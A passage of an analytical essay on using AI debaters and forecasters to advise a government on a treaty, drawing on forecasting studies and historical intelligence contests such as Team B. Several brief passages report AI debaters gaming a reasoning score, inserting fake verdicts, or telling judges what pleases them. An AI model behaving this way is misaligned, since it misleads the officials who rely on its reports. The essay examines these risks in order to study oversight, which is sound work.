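The outcomes A collects will also be subject to selection bias, because A will mostly sign agreements that its panel expects to hold. If the panel wrongly talked A out of good treaties, A would never see the evidence that the panel was wrong.

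### Using questions from the past

Researchers can avoid waiting for questions to resolve by back-testing, which means asking about past events as if they had not happened yet. In *Yesterday's Tomorrows*, an AI agent receives a question and a past date, researches the question in an archive, and gives a probability that the researchers score immediately.

The model may have read about the outcome in training. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable forecasting tasks, instructs the model never to rely on its memory of how the event turned out. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites research which found that such instructions do not reliably make a model act as if it doesn't know the outcome. A debate would have the same weakness. If Alice remembers that an old agreement collapsed, she can pick her facts accordingly, and the judge will seem more capable than it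 is.

Li and colleagues tested five models on the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, after the models' training had ended. They picked 11 moments in the war's first days, between 27 February and 6 March 2026. For each moment, they gave the models news that 12 outlets had published by then and asked questions such as whether Iran might try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. They later checked the answers to 42 of these questions against events.

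The score is one minus the average gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so a model that always gave a probability of 50 percent would score 0.50. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic effects (0.79) and worst on the spread of the war to more countries and the behaviour of Iran's new leadership (0.67 each). The treaty depends mostly on questions like those in the two lowest-scoring themes.

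These figures can mislead because the measure, unlike the Brier score, rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a forecast of 70 percent scores 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100 percent scores 0.70. Li and colleagues warn that a confident style can inflate a model's result, and they rely more on their reading of the models' reasoning. All 42 questions also concern one war.

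The models may also have seen some information from after the date of the question. The paper quotes an answer for 28 February in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader, which the paper's timeline puts on 3 March. A labelling mistake or a news page that its publisher later updated could explain this.

Li and colleagues counted an event as a "no" if it had not happened by the time they wrote, at least a week later. They stress that "not yet" is different from "never". A government that scored the treaty debate after six months would make the same compromise, because it would record compliance even if a breach came later.

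The study also shows what AI debaters might have argued about. On the eve of the strikes, the models had the same reports of a huge American build-up and of progress at talks in Geneva. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash read the build-up mainly as leverage for a deal, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that a force of that size had become too hard to withdraw without a result. Each model answered alone, but in a debate an opponent could have challenged the first two for being inconsistent, because all the models had treated strikes as imminent when answering a separate question.

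### When AI forecasters read each other's reasons

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) did let models respond to one another. They used 202 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, covering geopolitics, economics, technology and science. All the questions resolved after the models' training ended and before the analysis.

1. Three models each made a forecast and explained it.
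2. Each model read the other two forecasts and explanations.
3. Each gave a second forecast, which could be the same as the first.
4. The group's forecast was the median of the three, before and after.

Some groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others of three copies of one of these. In half the conditions all three members had the same background information, and in the other half each had a different part of it. The table shows average Brier scores:

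| Group | Information | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same | 0.162 | 0.153 | Yes (p = 0.014) |
| Three different models | Different | 0.153 | 0.145 | No |
| Three copies | Same | 0.171 | 0.177 | No |
| Three copies | Different | 0.169 | 0.170 | No |

On their main measure, which punishes confident errors more heavily, different models with the same information improved by about 4 percent. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies of a model share the same mistakes, so a copy's forecast offers no independent view. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that the experiment did not measure whether the different models actually made more distinct errors.

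The positive result is fragile. Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for the number of tests, and a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0125 for significance. Their figures imply that a repeat would need about 250 questions to have a fair chance of finding the same gain when models share information, and about 1,300 when they don't. The background information did not improve even the first forecasts, so the experiment could not show whether pooling useful evidence helps.

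The procedure also wasn't a debate in the sense that matters for the honest equilibrium, because nobody assigned sides, no model gained by defeating another, and no judge gave a verdict. Each model was told to weigh the other models' reasons but not to feel obliged to change its mind. The procedure relied on every model looking for the right answer, as did the disagreement resolution that Jiang and colleagues tested.

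As of October 2026, no published study appears to score adversarial AI debates on geopolitical forecasts against what later happened. The nearest work is cooperative. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) studies panels of AI forecasters that deliberate with different evidence. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) has a single model write both sides of an argument between two forecasters who disagree, to find the facts on which their disagreement depends.

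Researchers could test this properly by assigning sides on several hundred unrelated questions, recording the judges' probabilities before and after the debate, and giving other judges a single consultant instead of a debate. Comparing the two groups would be useful because the result might differ from the one on masks and aircraft. The survey reports a preregistered study in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when its instructions made it overconfident.

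### How good AI forecasters are

A debate about B's compliance is more useful if the debaters forecast better than the officials who listen to them. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov summarise early ForecastBench results for language models from 2024. The best models had a Brier score of about 0.122 (lower is better), even with access to a human crowd's forecasts. The general public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.096.

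People disagree about whether the best systems have since caught up with superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* claims in its title that they have. The blog's author tried two commercial AI forecasters on a question that will not resolve until 2040. One gave a probability of 7 percent and the other 8.8 percent, while a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong, and the author concedes that the ideal check would be to wait for the question to resolve.

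Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* is more sceptical, though the company sells human superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer. It points out that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, and that most of those had short horizons or came from regular data series. Good Judgment's clients ask more often about new geopolitical situations with little data.

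AI systems are therefore probably good enough to inform a panel on short-range questions with plenty of data. There is too little evidence of how they perform on questions like the treaty to know whether a government should trust their probabilities over its own analysts'.

### Human debates about risks decades away

People have held long, well-organised debates on questions that will not resolve for generations. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the chances of catastrophes by 2100. Eighty-nine of the participants were superforecasters, and most of the others were experts on particular risks. They worked first alone and then in teams, where they explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

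The AI experts and superforecasters spent months reading each other's arguments but persuaded each other very little. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. By the end, most participants could describe the other side's position well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

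The organisers also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. The best one was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap. Their main disagreement was about how the world works over long periods, and nothing likely to happen by 2030 would test that.

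In 2025, the institute scored the tournament's forecasts that had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. Accuracy on the resolved questions had no clear relationship with people's estimates of the long-term risk, so the scores could not show whose estimates to trust, even though the faster progress might seem to support the more worried side.

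In the treaty case, this suggests that A should not expect a debate to make its ministers agree, or take continued disagreement as proof that the debaters argued badly. It also limits what A can learn from short-range tests. A panel that forecasts next month's inspection results well might have no special insight into what B would have done after a refusal.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

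For questions that never resolve, researchers have proposed replacing the outcome with other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) call their version reciprocal scoring. A could use it to ask how likely B would be to race ahead if A refused:

1. A forms two panels that cannot communicate.
2. Each member of both panels estimates the probability.
3. A pays each member according to how close the estimate is to the other panel's median.

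A panel member who knows only that the other panel is careful and well informed should expect it to reach a sensible answer, so the best way to match that answer is to work it out. In an experiment on questions that did resolve, people paid for matching another panel forecast about as accurately as people paid for accuracy. Karger and colleagues also used the method to estimate how different policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, although most of those policies would never be tried.

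The method rewards a member for matching the other panel's answer, so it rewards the truth only if the other panel finds it. Suppose B has planted a forged document that convinces both panels that the chance of a race is 70 percent, when it is really 30. Under a squared penalty, a member who spots the forgery loses 0.16 by answering 30 percent and nothing by answering 70.

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) use a sequence of forecasters instead of two panels. Each forecaster sees the earlier forecasts before adding their own, and the market stops at a random point. The organisers treat a forecast from the end of the sequence as the outcome and pay earlier forecasters for moving the market towards it. This rewards people for contributing information that later participants will find convincing. Srinivasan and colleagues prove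 that honest reporting is an equilibrium under certain assumptions about participants' information.

If the last forecaster believes the forged document, however, everyone who moved the market towards 70 percent earns money. The forecaster who exposes the forgery gains only if later forecasters accept the correction. Schemes that pay for agreement can also have equilibria other than honesty. If forecasters all expect each other to repeat the official view, repeating it is the safe choice.

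AI forecasters make the problem worse. Two copies of one model can predict each other almost perfectly without looking at any evidence, so they would get excellent reciprocal scores whatever the truth. Different models trained on mostly the same text may predict each other almost as well. When the two methods are used to grade a debate, they can also make a bad verdict look sound. If both panels hear the same debate, Bob's misleading convoy story could move both of them by 20 points, and they would still agree. Repeating the debate with the speaking order reversed would not reveal this error either. Giving the second panel the evidence without the debate could reduce the danger.

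### Scoring the reasons

A government could grade the quality of the panel's reasoning and ignore outcomes. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 55,463 forecasts with written explanations from the IARPA tournament. GPT-4o marked each explanation for 60 patterns, such as the use of statistics about similar past cases, oversimplification and extreme confidence. The researchers combined the marks into one score and compared it with accuracy.

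The score is a weak guide to the accuracy of a single forecast. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.19, so it explains less than 4 percent of the variation. The correlation was 0.51 when scores were averaged over a season for forecasters who gave explanations for at least ten questions. The score was better at picking out bad reasoning than at telling good reasoning from excellent. A could therefore use it to send a weak verdict back for more work, but a high score on the treaty verdict would be little reason to trust that verdict.

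People did worse than the model when they rated explanations from the same tournament. Their ratings correlated at 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the model's score on the same sample. They strongly preferred long explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy, and they gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, the clearest warning sign in the data. In a second set of forecasts, human ratings did slightly better than the model on single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16), so the gap depends on the raters and the forecasts.

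The forecasters in the tournament were not writing for GPT-4o, but debaters trained against such a score would learn to cite past cases and sound modest whether or not they were right, much as Alice learned to insert fake verdicts in the mathematics experiments. The score also cannot detect a false premise that everyone shares. If ten analysts trust the forged document, they will all get high marks for explaining why B is about to race ahead, as long as they consider base rates, weigh objections and avoid extreme confidence.

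## Organised disagreement in human strategic assessment

Governments organised contests between advocates long before AI debate, often on questions they could not settle before acting. Historians have since learned the answers to a few of those questions from later events or newly opened archives, and can compare them with what each side argued.

### Team A and Team B

In the mid-1970s, American officials disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was building so many nuclear missiles only to deter an attack or to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. The CIA and other agencies gave their official answers in National Intelligence Estimates. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought these estimates understated Soviet progress. The board proposed that outside experts, later known as Team B, examine the same secret data to see whether it supported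 different conclusions.

William Colby, the director of central intelligence, put off the first proposal in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to the experiment in 1976. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), members of the advisory board helped select the outsiders. People who already thought the estimates too mild therefore had a say in who would challenge them. Two of the three B Teams studied technical subjects, missile accuracy and air defence. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. "Team A" was the group of analysts already writing that year's estimate.

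Pipes's team argued that the Soviet Union was building its forces to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. The team thought earlier analysts had missed this because they assumed that Soviet leaders shared American ideas about deterrence. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended Team B, summarised the official view as the more hesitant claim that Soviet leaders might be seeking such a capability but could not be sure it would work.

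The committee concluded that the make-up of Pipes's team had predetermined the outcome, because its members represented only part of the range of expert opinion. The agencies had also sent fairly junior specialists to argue with famous and articulate outsiders. The official estimate was a compromise among agencies that disagreed, and its only challengers on Soviet objectives thought it too mild. Nobody was assigned to argue that it overstated the threat. In the treaty case, this would be like letting Bob attack a cabinet paper that gives B a 60 percent chance of complying, but not letting Alice argue for a higher figure.

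### What the archives showed

Soviet documents later settled part of the dispute. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) uses them to show that American estimates had substantially overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Podvig argues that even with a theoretical ability to strike first, the Soviet Union probably could not have gained politically from that ability, because the result of an attack was so uncertain and American retaliatory forces were so strong.

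Anne Hessing Cahn's *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993) compares the team's forecasts with events. The team expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had 235. The team also found no sign that the Soviets had a new way to detect submarines without sound, yet suggested that they might already have deployed one. This reasoning is faulty because evidence of such a system would have made its existence more likely, so finding no evidence should have made it at least slightly less likely. A debater in the treaty case could make the same mistake by treating the lack of evidence for undeclared sites as proof of how well B hides them.

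The scholar Raymond Garthoff, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, concludes that virtually all of the team's criticisms proved wrong. Its supporters have a better case when they defend its criticism of the agencies' methods. Wallop pointed out that the estimates had erred in the same direction for ten years. The agencies had first predicted that the Soviets would not try to build as many missiles as America, and then that they were unlikely to build substantially more. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that a team meant to find out why the estimates were wrong had to consist of people who disagreed with them. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still credits the team with identifying lasting faults, such as rivalry between agencies and the habit of studying each weapons programme in isolation.

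*The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a comment in the CIA's own files, partly agrees. It calls the charge that the agencies always underestimated Soviet aims "far too simplistic", but accepts that they put too little effort into understanding how Soviet leaders thought. Team B could have been right about a weakness in the official reasoning and still wrong about the Soviet Union. A judge who rewards a debater for exposing such a weakness may also accept that debater's conclusion, even if it is no better supported than the opponent's.

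Contemporaries had trouble telling these apart. Moynihan wrote in 1978 that the team's view had gone "from heresy to respectability", but this showed only that the team had persuaded officials. The committee examined the procedure and declined to judge which side was right. Wallop objected that nobody can assess the quality of opposing arguments without deciding which is right.

His objection has force, because a well-conducted discussion doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The committee praised the technical teams for their constructive exchanges with the agencies, but one of them had studied missile accuracy, which Podvig found American estimates had overstated. However, the committee didn't need the Soviet archives to see that the selection of Pipes's team was one-sided and that the two sides were badly matched, or to recommend a broader panel.

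### Conditions for a fair contest

Four years before Team B, the political scientist Alexander George had set out what such contests need. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he proposed that a president should hear competing advocates from within the government, under three conditions:

1. No side has a large advantage in power, competence, information, analytical staff or bargaining skill.
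2. The president or a close aide takes part, to monitor the contest and correct imbalances.
3. There is enough time for real debate.

George wanted the aide managing the process to remain neutral, since an aide who is also an advocate has a reason to favour one side. The contest over Soviet objectives did not meet the first two conditions, because the debaters were unequal and, as the committee found, officials had monitored Pipes's team loosely.

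Two copies of one AI system meet part of the first condition because they have the same skill and can read the same files. Their tasks may still be unequal, as when Alice must defend twenty steps and Bob needs to refute only one. Meeting the second condition is up to A's government. If the minister who wants to refuse the treaty also writes the question, sets the time limit and selects the evidence, the contest will be unfair even if the debaters are equal.

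Even a fair contest may not change a leader's mind. Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), warned that multiple advocacy can make a question look so ambiguous that leaders feel free to follow their existing preferences. The forecasters who spent months debating long-range risks also barely changed one another's views.

### Dissent as a job

Instead of recruiting a rival team, a government can assign someone to disagree. In the 1960s, George Ball, a senior State Department official, sincerely opposed escalating the war in Vietnam. James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy in the same administration, recalled in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) that colleagues made Ball their resident devil's advocate. This let Ball feel that he had spoken up and the others feel that they had listened, while the policy stayed the same.

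Before October 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli air bases, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The two countries attacked together on 6 October. Military intelligence afterwards set up a permanent office to argue against its own assessments.

Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Israeli military intelligence, describes the office in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its staff are experienced officers, respected by the analysts, who write papers opposing the main assessment and examine sudden dangers that the rest of the defence establishment thinks unlikely. Their papers go directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers, so a superior who dislikes a paper cannot easily stop it.

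These rules protect dissenters from being outranked, but they don't help a leader judge when the dissent is right. If the office would argue for war whenever the analysts expected peace, the fact that it disagrees is not evidence of war, and only its reasons can be. The office did not prevent the surprise of the Hamas attack on 7 October 2023, but that one failure does not show how useful it has been overall. Its successes are hard to count because, when Israel prepares after a warning and no attack comes, the warning may have been false or the preparations may have deterred the enemy. Finding out would require knowing what the enemy would have done if Israel had not prepared.

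### Experiments on assigned disagreement

In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways for groups of business students to recommend a strategy for a company:

- **Dialectical inquiry.** Part of the group wrote a plan and listed its assumptions. The rest argued for opposite assumptions and a rival plan.
- **Devil's advocacy.** The rest of the group criticised the plan but did not offer another.
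- **Consensus.** The whole group talked until it agreed.

The two methods that required conflict, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied with their groups and more willing to accept the decision. This could matter to a cabinet that has to carry out its decision together.

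Charles Schwenk's meta-analysis of such experiments, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), found that devil's advocacy worked better than relying on an expert's unchallenged advice, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. AI debate most resembles dialectical inquiry when two systems defend rival answers, and devil's advocacy when there is a single critic. The human evidence therefore gives a government little reason to assume that a second complete case will help more than good criticism of the first.

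Some of these experiments asked people to predict numbers, so researchers could check the answers. The company cases had no known best strategy, so judges rated the groups' work instead. These ratings can show that conflict makes people state and examine their assumptions, but not that the recommended strategy would have succeeded. A group told to attack assumptions may also score well partly because it produces a more thorough document. In the IARPA forecasting tournament, human ratings of explanations were only weakly related to accuracy.

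*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that heard a sincere dissenter with groups that heard someone told to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to think of more and better solutions than role-played dissent did, even when the devil's advocate actually held the assigned view. The study measured the number and quality of ideas, not whether anyone reached a correct decision.

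AI debaters usually argue on assignment, so a panel might dismiss them as people dismissed the role-players, or it might take them more seriously because both sides are openly doing the same job. The experiment with human dissenters doesn't show which is more likely. A government that tests the systems for tailoring before assigning sides could also tell the panel which answer each system preferred, but if both preferred the same answer, the debater assigned the other one will start at a disadvantage.

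### The odds on Abbottabad

In the spring of 2011, President Obama's advisers disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The planners wrote down very little, and two of them warned in an interview with CTC Sentinel that they might misremember details. The surviving numbers therefore differ between accounts.

*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) draws on published histories for officials' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. The leader of the CIA team said 95 percent, most advisers said about 80, and Michael Morell, then a senior CIA official, said 60. The lowest estimates were 40 or even 30 percent. Michael Vickers, a senior Pentagon official, gave his own estimate as 80 percent in *Transcript from background interview with Mark Boal and Katherine Bigelow* (2011).

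Vickers stressed that everyone had the same evidence. Morell attributed the differences to past experience. His work on the mistaken judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had made him more cautious about circumstantial evidence. Kompas (2011) similarly reported that officials who had been present during failed operations tended to be less sure. Another briefing on the same evidence would probably not have resolved this kind of disagreement.

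Obama complained that the numbers "disguised uncertainty" and put the odds at about 50/50. Friedman and Zeckhauser think he gave too much weight to the low estimates, since the estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent average 69 percent. *The Point Of Probabilities*, on the economist John Kay's website, disputes that Obama meant 50/50 as a literal estimate.

Averaging advisers' estimates makes sense only if they have the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start by giving a war a 5 percent chance. One learns of secret arms imports and raises her estimate to 30 percent, while the other learns of air force exercises and raises his to 40 percent. The average is 35 percent, but someone who knew both facts should go higher than either analyst. If the facts are independent, adding the two analysts' updates in log-odds gives about 84 percent. A panel that averages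 the final estimates of two AI debaters needs to know whether they had the same evidence.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also argue that the lowest estimate should have counted for less, because it came from a "red team" whose job was to be sceptical. Other accounts make this less certain. Vickers recalled that the National Counterterrorism Center had offered to reassess the evidence and look for other explanations. One member of its team became "Mr Forty Percent", but others gave 60 or 70 per cent. In CBS News' *Retired Admiral Bill McRaven and Michael Morell on the Raid*, Morell describes a separate CIA review by four analysts from outside the counterterrorism team, who thought bin Laden was there but were less confident than the people working on the case. A leader should not discount doubts that came from checking the evidence as if the dissenter had been told what to conclude.

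Bin Laden was in the compound, but a single outcome is weak evidence about which estimate was best. It favours the 95 percent estimate over the 40 percent estimate by only a little more than two to one.

The advisers made more progress on what to do. Vickers recalled that an option with overwhelming early support was dropped before the final choice, and that about 85 percent of the senior officials eventually favoured a raid. Soldiers on the ground could identify bin Laden, and if he was not there, they might leave without killing anyone. An air strike could kill bystanders and leave no proof of who had died. The advisers could therefore agree on a raid without agreeing on how likely he was to be there. In the treaty case, debaters might help more by looking for terms that A could accept whether B complies or cheats than by arguing over whether the chance of compliance is 60 or 70 percent.

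Friedman and Zeckhauser add that advisers should say how much new information could change their estimates. By about February, the CIA had told its director that waiting was unlikely to produce much better evidence, which was a reason to decide soon. Both debaters could be asked which report due in the next month might change their probability, and by how much. If neither can name one, a short delay would gain little.

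### What AI advocates would change

Some human weaknesses should matter less with AI debaters. A junior analyst may hesitate to contradict a minister, and Wallop complained that experts hedge so that they can later claim to have been right. An AI debater doesn't tire and has no promotion at stake, although training can still lead it to say what pleases the judge. A government could run the same debate with several pairs of systems, or assign an advocate to every serious position instead of only one side of the official estimate.

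Someone would still have to choose those positions. Senator Gary Hart believed that the Team B exercise was little more than cover for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. A's ministers could do something similar by holding ten debates and publishing the one that suits them. The leaks about Team B gave the public a garbled, one-sided account, and an official with a long AI transcript could easily leak only one side's best speeches. A could limit this by setting the questions, the number of debates and the release rules before anyone sees a verdict.

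The volume of argument that AI debate could produce has no good human precedent. Team B and the agencies confronted each other formally three times, and Obama could ask everyone in the room for advice. Two AI systems could write more in an afternoon than either group could read in a month, and the people judging them would still get tired. Adding more AI advocates might not add variety either. Obama's advisers differed partly because they had lived through different failures, but a hundred copies of one model have all had the same training.
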